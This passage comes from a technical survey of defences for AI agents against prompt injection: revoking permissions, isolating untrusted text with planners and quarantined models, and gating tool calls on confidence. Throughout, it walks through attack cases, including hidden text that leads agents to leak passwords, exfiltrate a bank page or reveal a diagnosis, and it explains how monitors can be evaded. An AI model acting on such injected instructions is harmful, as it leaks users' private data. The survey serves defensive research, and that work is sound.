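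This is the same separation that ToolFence makes between the agent and the component that grants permissions. But the first version tracked only the set of sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker explains how origins enter the sets but not whether any leave during a session, and gives no attack success rates.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI features in January and February 2026. In their example, a hostile page contains a frame from another site, such as the user's bank. When the user asks for a summary, hidden text tells the agent to include the frame's contents and type the result into a form that submits itself to the attacker. This works only if the other site allows pages to embed it and the user is logged in there. A hostile embedded advertisement can also steal from the page around it.

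They carried out this theft on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. They found that the attack would also be possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet if a prompt injection succeeded. Chrome's result is unsurprising if it was still running the simpler version of its origin sets. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection at the time, but their agents could do less. The browsers may have changed since.

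### Finished tasks and untrusted input as triggers

A finished task and the arrival of untrusted text are different reasons to withdraw a permission. The table shows how each system treats them.

| System | What ends a permission | What untrusted text changes |
|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | the end of the work that needed it, or a person's decision | nothing |
| DelegateGuard | revocation of the grant or of one it came from, for example when the user cancels | nothing |
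| PACE | expiry or a spent budget | can block the call it influenced |
| ToolFence | a use limit, a change of stage or the end of the task | nothing |
| AIRGuard | a number of steps, a deadline or the end of the task | can lead to stricter checks on a call it influenced |
| Agent Origin Sets | the sets apply to one session | nothing, though a separate detector can block actions |

None of these capability systems withdraws a capability merely because the agent has read a stranger's text, although the context labels in FIDES and in Microsoft's framework have that effect. AIRGuard and PACE come closest, but they respond to the particular call and leave the agent's other permissions in place.

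Neither trigger covers every risk. Under PORTICO, a hostile comment in the serialization file could make the agent sabotage that file while the grant is still open. A context label would prevent this if the software recognised the comment as untrusted, but it would not revoke a forgotten permission in a context labelled trusted. With both triggers, the triage agent could lose `write_file` when a stranger's report arrives, regain it for one file when a maintainer approves a specific edit, and lose it again once the edit is done.

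### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation affects only later calls, so withdrawing `post_comment` can't recall passwords that the agent has already posted. Santos-Grueiro notes that a call approved just before revocation may still go through unless the software checks the handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

Revoking a permission also leaves the model's context intact. An agent that read `.env` before losing access still has the passwords in its conversation, and can send them using any remaining permission that allows sending data. Preventing this requires putting a confidentiality label on the passwords as well as revoking the file permission.

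An agent's memory can retain instructions after they have been revoked. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems, several of which can mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it. In each of nine scenarios, they stored an old rule and its replacement. In one, the old rule allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release, and the new rule forbade this. They then asked an ordinary question and let one of nine models choose an action.

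Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with a setting that includes expired records both returned the revoked rule in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above its replacement. Across both systems, the models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The models received the text of the two rules without the mark showing which was invalid, so they had little basis for choosing correctly. Asking them to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. With a filter that removed revoked records before they reached the model, the models never took the unsafe action in 1,620 trials.

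The filter works only if the memory system records the revocation and makes that record available to the application. When Shen and colleagues supplied the rule change as ordinary text, three systems recorded it in none of the nine scenarios. A fourth, Zep, recorded it in six but did not show the record to the application. An integrity label wouldn't help, because the organisation wrote both rules and the old one is as trusted as the new.

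A capability check outside the model limits the harm from outdated records in an agent's memory. ToolFence treats a remembered approval as data, so an old note that the user allowed a payment can lead the agent to propose a payment but can't authorise it. The check is less useful when the agent's job is to apply a remembered rule, because an agent with current permission to approve releases can still approve one under last year's policy.

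## Isolating untrusted text so that the agent keeps its permissions

Blocking consequential actions whenever the context is untrusted makes an agent much less useful. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo's simulated tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With no restrictions, the agent completed 75.0% of office tasks and 93.3% of tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. When the software tracked labels and enforced policies on them, it completed 37.0% of the office tasks and 20.0% of the Slack tasks, even though nobody was attacking it. A single email body, or a channel name that an outsider could have chosen, was enough to block most of what the agent needed to do next.

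The context becomes untrusted because the model reads the untrusted text. If the model that chooses the tool calls, known as the planner, never reads it, the context stays trusted and the agent keeps its permissions. This works as follows:

1. A tool returns untrusted text. The software stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. If the task requires somebody to read the text, the software sends it to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
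3. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a new variable, which is also labelled untrusted.
4. The planner requests a tool call with a variable's name as an argument, and the software fills in the contents just before the call runs.

The triage agent's planner would receive a name such as `var_1` in place of the bug report. It could have the quarantined model copy out the error message, and could then post a reply that quotes it. The footer would never reach the planner, so it would not lead the planner to open `.env`. If a maintainer then asked the agent to fix a typo in the README, `write_file` would still be available.

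### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this division between a privileged model with tools and a quarantined model without them. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between the two. When a user requests a summary of their latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model issues an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`, and the controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply to the user.

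Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can show the model's answer to the privileged model after checking that it is in the set.

Willison called the design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The user still reads the quarantined model's output, so an attacker could use a summary to persuade the user to copy private data into a hostile website.

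### CaMeL

Keeping untrusted text from the planner protects the choice of tools but not the arguments passed to them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker using the planned tools.

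CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by having the planner write a whole program from the user's request, before any tool has run. For the triage agent, the program might be:

```
report = read_issue(212)
error = ask_quarantined("Copy out the error message", report)
post_comment(212, "We are looking into this: " + error)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities". Here `error` inherits the tags of `report`. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the policies are Python functions that the interpreter evaluates at each tool call. A policy for sending email could require a trusted recipient, so an address taken from the meeting notes would fail unless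 the user approved it, either beforehand or when asked.

Untrusted text can't add a step to a program that already exists, but it can affect which branch the program takes at an `if` statement. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and repeat a criticism from Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these influences. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if an email contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is absent, the interpreter may leave `urgent` labelled trusted, although its value depended on the email.

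Refusals can also reveal information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about small example plans for two-model agents. In one plan that uses tags, no message leaves the system, no matter what the quarantined model does. But an attacker who can see the arguments of refused calls learns about private notes whenever the quarantined model's answer depends on them. Showing only the refused tool's name is safe.

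CaMeL's designers don't consider prompt injection solved. According to Willison, they acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who must approve many actions may stop reading the requests.

### How FIDES chooses what to hide

Like an ordinary agent, the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context label and hides only the fields that would make the context more restricted. The planner might therefore see an email's trusted timestamp, with variable names in place of the subject and body. If the context is already untrusted, more untrusted text would not restrict it further, so FIDES leaves that text visible.

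The planner has two extra tools. `query_llm` sends a question and some variables to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. `inspect` reveals a variable's contents to the planner, and the context then takes the variable's label. A FIDES planner can therefore read anything it needs to, but may lose permissions by doing so.

Microsoft's Agent Framework has a version of this that hides untrusted results by default, although the triage walkthrough turns the feature off to show that the policy checks work without it. Hiding the results requires a second model call, and the main model has to work from summaries instead of the original text.

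### Three requests about email

Costa and colleagues use three requests to show what the planner can do without reading the emails.

The simplest request is to send the top three emails to someone as a Slack message. The planner calls `read_emails(number=3)`, which returns the variable `#read_emails_0`, and passes that variable to `send_message`. The request alone determines both calls.

If the user wants a summary instead, the planner adds a call to `query_llm` between the other two calls and sends the variable that `query_llm` returns. The planner still doesn't need to read the emails.

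The third request is to check whether an email asks for a meeting and, if so, to create a calendar event. Here the planner can't tell from the request whether to call `set_event`. Costa and colleagues express the difference formally. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the stored data is d. A task is data-independent if some sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

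Forwarding and summarising meet this condition because a variable can stand for whatever the emails contain. Tasks that don't meet it, such as the meeting request, are data-dependent. A correct sequence for that request must include `set_event` if an email asks for a meeting and omit it otherwise, so no sequence is correct in both cases.

A CaMeL program can handle the meeting request with an `if` statement that the planner never sees resolved. A FIDES planner needs the answer before it can choose the next step, but inspecting the emails would make the context untrusted and block `set_event`. FIDES therefore restricts what the planner can learn:

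1. The planner calls `read_emails`.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and requires a yes-or-no answer.
3. It inspects that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to `set_event`.

The software enforces the yes-or-no format through constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing any token that would break it. A hostile email can change the answer, but it can't get a sentence through to the planner. The answer remains untrusted, but FIDES's labels also record the data's type. The designer can therefore write a policy with a limited form of endorsement, under which `set_event` may follow an untrusted yes-or-no value but not untrusted free text.

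An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits. That is one bit for yes or no, and about 1.6 bits if the quarantined model chooses among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email.

### When one bit is enough to do harm

The bound limits how much information an attacker can pass to the planner, but a short answer can still have serious consequences. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book it if the rating is above 4. The agent queries the quarantined model, inspects the answer "true" and books the hotel. A dishonest hotelier who could plant text in the reviews would only need to change that answer. Similarly, if the triage agent applied a stranger's patch whenever the quarantined model classified it as harmless, the attacker would only need to get the model to output "yes".

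The bound also applies only to the planner's decision. In the meeting example, the event details reach `set_event` through a variable of unlimited length, so an email that causes a false "yes" may also determine the title, the time and the people invited. The integrity check that Costa and colleagues used in their AgentDojo tests ignored the labels of arguments. To prevent an email from controlling these details, a designer would need a separate rule for each argument, such as requiring invitees to come from the user's contacts.

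Repeated questions weaken the bound further, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES for agents that operate a computer screen by letting the planner see yes-or-no values. With unlimited checks on one hidden variable, the planner could eventually learn everything in it, so the adapted system caps the number of steps. An honest planner has little reason to reconstruct a hostile message letter by letter, but with the cap, safety doesn't depend on that assumption.

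A one-bit answer seems acceptable when the user could tolerate either outcome, even if an attacker had chosen it. An unwanted calendar entry that invites nobody is usually tolerable, but an unwanted payment isn't.

### FIDES's results on AgentDojo

The table shows results with GPT-4o. The attack column counts successful injections, based on Costa and colleagues' manual review of the benchmark's scoring. The other columns give the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

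| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policy checks, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables that nothing can read, with checks | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

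With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the agent that hid nothing. It did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables and hiding text had little benefit, since many tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. Without checks, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded. Variables alone aren't enough, because the planner sometimes inspected hostile text and nothing then limited what it did.

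Two choices by Costa and colleagues limit what the zeros show. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not whether a developer would get them right. They also excluded attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular destination.

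With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 64.5% of office tasks, 68.0% of travel tasks, 56.2% of banking tasks and 54.3% of Slack tasks with checks on. This was 16 points better on average than checks without hiding. Without any protection, o1 completed 96.2% of banking tasks and 87.6% of Slack tasks, so the cost in those areas was still large. The mix of tasks explains much of it:

| Share of tasks (%) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
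|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no reading needed | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data-independent, quarantined model must read | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data-dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

The two data-independent types make up 56.2% of banking tasks and 57.1% of Slack tasks, which is close to what FIDES achieved with o1. A better model could probably gain much more in office and travel work. In banking and Slack, most of the remaining gains would have to come from data-dependent tasks. Yes-or-no answers might let the agent complete some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues did not use constrained decoding in these tests, so the results don't show how many.

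### Results with newer models

Kolluri and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and included PRUDENTIA, their policy-aware version of FIDES. Before revealing a variable, PRUDENTIA must give a reason and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

| Agent with GPT-5 | Tasks completed with no approvals (%) | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals (%) | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
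| Approval for every consequential action | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Labels and policy checks, nothing hidden | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

Again in runs without attacks, PRUDENTIA thus completed as many tasks without approvals as the ordinary agent did with a person approving everything. The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also cost more with that model, at roughly 4 to 6 US cents per task, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and about 1 cent or less without hiding.

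On WASP, a test of browsing agents, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without needing any approvals. But the test's only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers wrote.

CaMeL also reduces task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that one agent divides among four others. CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program too early. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed a step the program didn't include. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without accounting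 for the change.

### Several agents

Isolation can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never read the entry, but the program it wrote inserted the summary into the instructions for a notification agent. The notification agent trusted everything in those instructions and wrote a program that also sent the email.

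Under mild assumptions, this problem is provably possible in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, which must not depend on any tool output, and the other contains variables that the receiving planner can't read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack attempts per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the new rule reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

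These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not show general robustness, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

Dividing work among agents can also reduce label creep, because text that one agent reads doesn't automatically enter another's context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sources of a restrictive label, and distributed the calls among agents. An agent took on the label of anything it received or passed along. They measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

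The fewest calls were affected when every agent could contact every other directly. With five agents and four restricted calls, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator, about 4 points higher in a hierarchy and about 3 points higher in a ring. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving all the restricted tools to a few of them. But no arrangement eliminated the problem, and directly linking 20 agents creates 190 connections to monitor, compared with 10 for five agents.

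The simulation counted affected calls, not failed tasks, so its results may not reflect how many tasks would fail. In the simulation, a coordinator also became restricted by whatever it forwarded. In a system like multi-CaMeL, the coordinator's planner can forward a variable without reading it, so a central coordinator may be less of a problem there.

### Whether FIDES leaves enforcement to the model

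In Costa and colleagues' published algorithm for FIDES, ordinary code checks the policy after the model requests a call and before the tool executes. Microsoft's version also puts the check in software around the model, and its triage example assumes that the hidden footer has already fooled the model. The model chooses which calls to request and which variables to inspect, but it can't turn off the check. This design contradicts the claim in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, so that an attacker who confuses the model can get past it. Shim and colleagues didn't run FIDES in their comparison, because it had a different purpose and didn't fit their benchmark.

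Their attacks do expose a problem that labels might not catch. In their example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants to learn it. Without using a hidden instruction, Emily can invite the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, or give it a list of true and false records and ask it to delete the false ones, which confirms the rest. Three such tactics extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent whose prompt told it to verify identity and obtain consent.

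FIDES would stop the agent from writing the diagnosis on the shared page if the software labelled Mark's records correctly, treated the page as visible to Emily, and labelled her request untrusted. If it labelled her request trusted, a policy that accepts either a trusted context or permitted readers would let the diagnosis through. The deletions contain no private text, so FIDES would block them only if the designer required a trusted context for deletions or treated an edit to the page as a message to its readers.

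Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the records with the proposed output and labels the output "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". FlowSeal reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of items, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. This is a good result against persuasion, but FlowSeal's final decision relies on a model's judgement, and its confidentiality theorem does not cover that model's mistakes. Shim and colleagues also did not design FlowSeal to prevent prompt injection.

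### False summaries and instructions inside documents

A quarantined model can still be fooled by the text it reads. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make it return an empty summary. The planner, which never sees the email, would pass on an empty or false summary. The software can mark the summary as untrusted on the user's screen. A policy can also block the agent from sending text that came from an untrusted source, but then the agent couldn't forward a summary of a stranger's email.

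Isolation also can't help when the user wants the agent to follow an untrusted document. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment or updating the user's details. The planner has to read the file to know what to do, and FIDES then blocks the payment by design. The software can't distinguish an attacker's line from a legitimate one, as with the to-do lists that AttriGuard leaves out. The user can endorse the file after reading it or approve each payment.

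## Gating tool calls on confidence and on agreement between sources

Unlike labels, confidence gates estimate how likely each proposed tool call is to be right. Comparing sources can inform that estimate, for example when a bug report contradicts the maintainers' notes.

### Answers, calls and inputs

Suppose the triage agent has read the hostile bug report and proposes to open `.env`. The word "confidence" could then refer to any of these:

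- the probability that the agent's final answer will be correct
- the probability that this tool, with these arguments, is the right next step
- the probability that the text behind the call is accurate and honest

A high value for one is weak evidence about the others. If the model believes the footer's claim that a maintainer authorised access to the project's secrets, it may be very confident that opening `.env` is the right next step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate calibration and thresholds for tool calls and final answers, because mistakes in each have different consequences.

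*Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports how confident two versions of Laya, a model that chooses among named options, were when injected text changed their answers. The median probability of the chosen option was 0.85 for the released version and 0.97 for a fine-tuned one. The probability was above 0.9 in 43% of these cases for the released version and 69% for the fine-tuned one, so a gate that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would have missed them. High confidence before an attack gave limited protection, since injections still succeeded 48% and 39% of the time, respectively, on the quarter of items where each version was most confident without an attack.

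Some hijacks may raise the entropy of a model's output, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) interprets unusually high entropy as a sign of conflict between the original and injected instructions. A gate could stop tool calls with high entropy, but the results for Laya show that low entropy is poor evidence of safety.

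### When the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit if it is not. Acting has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, and doing nothing has a value of zero. The agent should therefore act only if

(1 − p)B > pL, which means p < B/(B + L).

If the benefit B and the loss L are equal, the limit is 50%. If B = 1 and L = 1,000, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A reply that saves a maintainer one minute but might leak passwords that take two working days to replace would have about those values.

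The limit on p is lower when the agent can ask a person. If asking causes a loss of c and the person always decides correctly, acting without asking is better only when p is below c/L. With c = 0.05, the limit falls to 0.005%. If the person catches only a share q of harmful calls, the limit is c/(qL), or about 0.04% when q is 13.6%, the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment.

The underlying idea is Chow's rule from 1970, which Lin and colleagues apply to agents. A classifier should abstain when its highest probability falls below a threshold set by the penalties for abstaining and for being wrong. They add that risk alone may not determine what an agent should do. Of two equally risky situations, a quick question may resolve one, while it is already too late to fix the other.

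Another problem is that the rule requires the probability of harm, whereas most available scores estimate whether the agent will complete its task. A triage agent that quotes the wrong source file fails at its task but does no harm, while a hijacked one may answer the report well and leak a password in the same comment.

### Calibration at one in a thousand

Estimates are calibrated if the calls given a certain probability of harm turn out to be harmful at that rate. Researchers usually summarise this with expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, often ten, and average the gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

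This average can be small even when the error in the tail is disastrous. Suppose a gate assigns a 0.1% risk to calls of which 2% are harmful. The gap is only 1.9 percentage points, which would be excellent compared with the results reported for agents. But with L = 1,000, each call has an expected loss of 20 and an expected benefit of just under 1.

Checking the tail takes a lot of data. If a developer examines n calls that the gate would allow and finds no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful calls could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls if none are harmful, or about 4,700 if one is. As with Sightline's threshold, the result holds only for later calls that resemble the ones examined.

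### Where the estimate comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation uses the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote the call. A common version is the geometric mean of these probabilities, (t₁ × … × tₙ)^(1/n), which corrects for the length of the call. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score for models that write code to solve mathematics problems. If the code's score is above a tuned threshold, the software prompts the model to accept the result, and otherwise to reconsider its reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, but a wrong decision by this gate can lead only to a wrong answer.

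A developer can also ask the model to state its probability of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains an agent to state this probability more accurately by rewarding each stated confidence c with 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success.

Repeated sampling runs the agent several times and measures how much the runs agree. For two runs, one measure divides the number of distinct tools used in both by the number used in either. If the agent's task includes an action with real effects, such as a payment, each run would repeat it, so a gate that uses this method needs a simulated environment for the extra runs.

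Trained heads are small classifiers that read the model's internal state. *MICE for CATs* (2025) decodes an output from each intermediate layer, compares it with the final output, and trains a classifier on the similarities. Its evaluation weighs the rewards of correct tool calls against the risks of wrong ones, which is close to the threshold rule. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) averages the internal states at an agent's actions and trains a classifier to predict whether the task succeeded. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which users of closed models usually lack.

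### AgentTrust's step function

Some gates use numbers that a developer chose by hand. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes software that checks each proposed call against 170 rules and 42 text patterns, then returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. It attaches a confidence score as follows:

| What the software found | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A suspicious sequence of calls in the session | 0.97 |
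| Both a risky pattern and a rule violation | 0.95 |
| Only one of these | 0.80 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.60 |
| An internal error, which leads to review | 0.30 |

Yang chose the values so that stronger evidence of danger gives a higher score. The score is not the probability that a call is safe, so 0.60 does not mean that 40% of allowed calls are dangerous. A routine `git status` gets 0.60 and a detected attack gets 0.97, so a developer who ran every call scoring above 0.9 would run the most suspicious ones. The benchmarks tested calls in isolation, so they gave no evidence about the 0.97 level, which depends on a sequence of calls.

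The error rates are more useful than the scores. On 300 scenarios, the rules let through 5.4% of the calls they should have blocked and flagged 2.3% of the safe ones. Whether that keeps dangerous calls below 0.1% of those let through depends on how often the agent proposes them. If 1% of its proposals are dangerous, about 0.06% of the calls let through will be. If 5% are dangerous, about 0.3% will be. A successful injection could raise the rate of dangerous proposals enough to exceed the limit, even with the same gate.

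Adding a language model as a second judge reduced missed dangerous calls to 0.8% but raised false flags to 9.0%. With B = 1, L = 1,000 and 1% of proposals dangerous, the second judge would prevent an expected loss of about 0.46 per call and reduce the expected benefit by at most about 0.07. If the only risk is harmless errors in a developer's own test folder, the extra interruptions would probably not be worthwhile.

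### Overconfidence in agents that use tools

Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, and that all three predicted higher rates. In the paper's opening example, the agent's estimated chance of success rises from 72% before it writes any code to 78% partway through.

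The type of tool also affects how confident a model is in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools on questions that every version answered wrongly. Its average confidence rose from 0.88 without search to 0.95 when trained to use search on one set of questions, and from 0.86 to 0.97 on another. With a code interpreter, its confidence on a set of mathematics problems fell from 0.97 to 0.89. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy search results and the definite feedback from running code. Calibration training reduced search agents' calibration error by up to 68%. Without such training, a confidence gate may allow more tool calls just after the agent reads the open web.

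Averages can also hide when an agent is overconfident. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions in up to six steps and estimate its chance of success at each step. The estimates were about 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A correction fitted to all the steps together cut the overall calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%) but was overconfident at every step, with an overall error of 24.8 points. Too few runs reached the last steps to measure them precisely, but late overconfidence is especially worrying for an agent that reads first and acts at the end.

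Good estimates for individual steps don't give a good estimate for the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives 25%. If both steps depend on the same fact, they may succeed or fail together, in which case the true chance is 50%. If each succeeds only when the other fails, the true chance is zero.

Hathidara's training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85 on three sets of simulated tasks. AUROC is the probability that a step from a successful run scores higher than one from a failed run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, a predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written scored between 0.79 and 0.86. In live tests on one set of tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, still more than a hundred times the 0.1% limit.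 The trained agent was also better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which a gate must do to catch a single wrong call.

### Scores that fail in a new setting

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether confidence scores that work for question answering also work for agents. It used five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

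| Type of score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.63 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | one model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between tools used in repeated runs | three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between final messages | three more runs and a comparison model | 0.60 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | three more runs and three model calls | 0.69 |

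These averages are biased upward because they use the best version of each score for each combination of model and task, chosen after the results were in. Among the token-probability scores, 91 of 240 AUROC results were below 0.5, meaning successful runs tended to get lower scores than failed ones in those cases. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the run and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. For GPT-4o-mini, a score based on the least confident turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on shop tasks and 0.24 on telecoms tasks. Many of the samples were small, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

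All these scores use completed runs, which aren't available when a tool call is gated. In a test closer to real use, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation so far and resampled only the next action. The best AUROC was 0.59. They warn against using any of the scores as a safety gate without first testing it on the model and tasks in question.

### Threshold and estimator in robotics

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, found that the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of uncertainty score. Their system recognises human activities from sensor data, and a robot acts on the result only if the uncertainty is low enough. On one dataset, acting on only the most confident tenth of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Switching between two common uncertainty scores changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. In a simple navigation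 simulation, loosening the threshold raised the collision rate from 7% to 35%.

The choice of score can still matter for an agent. The seven scores came from closely related classifiers and ranked errors in nearly the same order, whereas the scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tested often disagreed. Gaus and colleagues also found that uncertainty ranked errors reliably only once the underlying system reached a certain accuracy, which ranged from 33% to 70% depending on the data. Detection of activities missing from the training data was close to chance. The error rate was 19.9% even among the most confident tenth, and a strict threshold can't reduce risk to 0.1% if the score doesn't separate safe cases from dangerous ones that finely.

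### Detecting that sources disagree

Confidence scores measure how sure the model is, but some mistakes are easier to find by comparing its sources. For example, the agent may confidently follow the maintainers' outdated build notes, and a stranger's report that the recommended compiler setting fails is then the best available warning.

To use such a warning, a gate could identify the claim a tool call depends on, collect each source's statements about it, and have a model judge whether they conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a usable rubric for the last step. It counts contradictory facts, significantly different figures or dates, and opposing conclusions as conflicts, but not different wording, extra detail or compatible additions. The rubric also covers whether the agent acknowledged the conflict or blended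 the sources into one conclusion.

Leaving the agent to weigh conflicting sources on its own seems unwise. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested 12 models on conflicts between text and structured databases and found that they often failed to distinguish the conflicting evidence. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed the most recent source more consistently than explicit information about reliability. An attacker could exploit that by putting a recent date on a false report.

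Models can also rely too much or too little on a tool that contradicts them. *MemToC* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents overwhelmingly adopted tool outputs even when they could check the tool's reliability. But the mathematics models in Xu and colleagues' study often relied on their own reasoning instead of the tool's result, and at least 15% of their wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result.

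### Whether disagreement should reduce permissions

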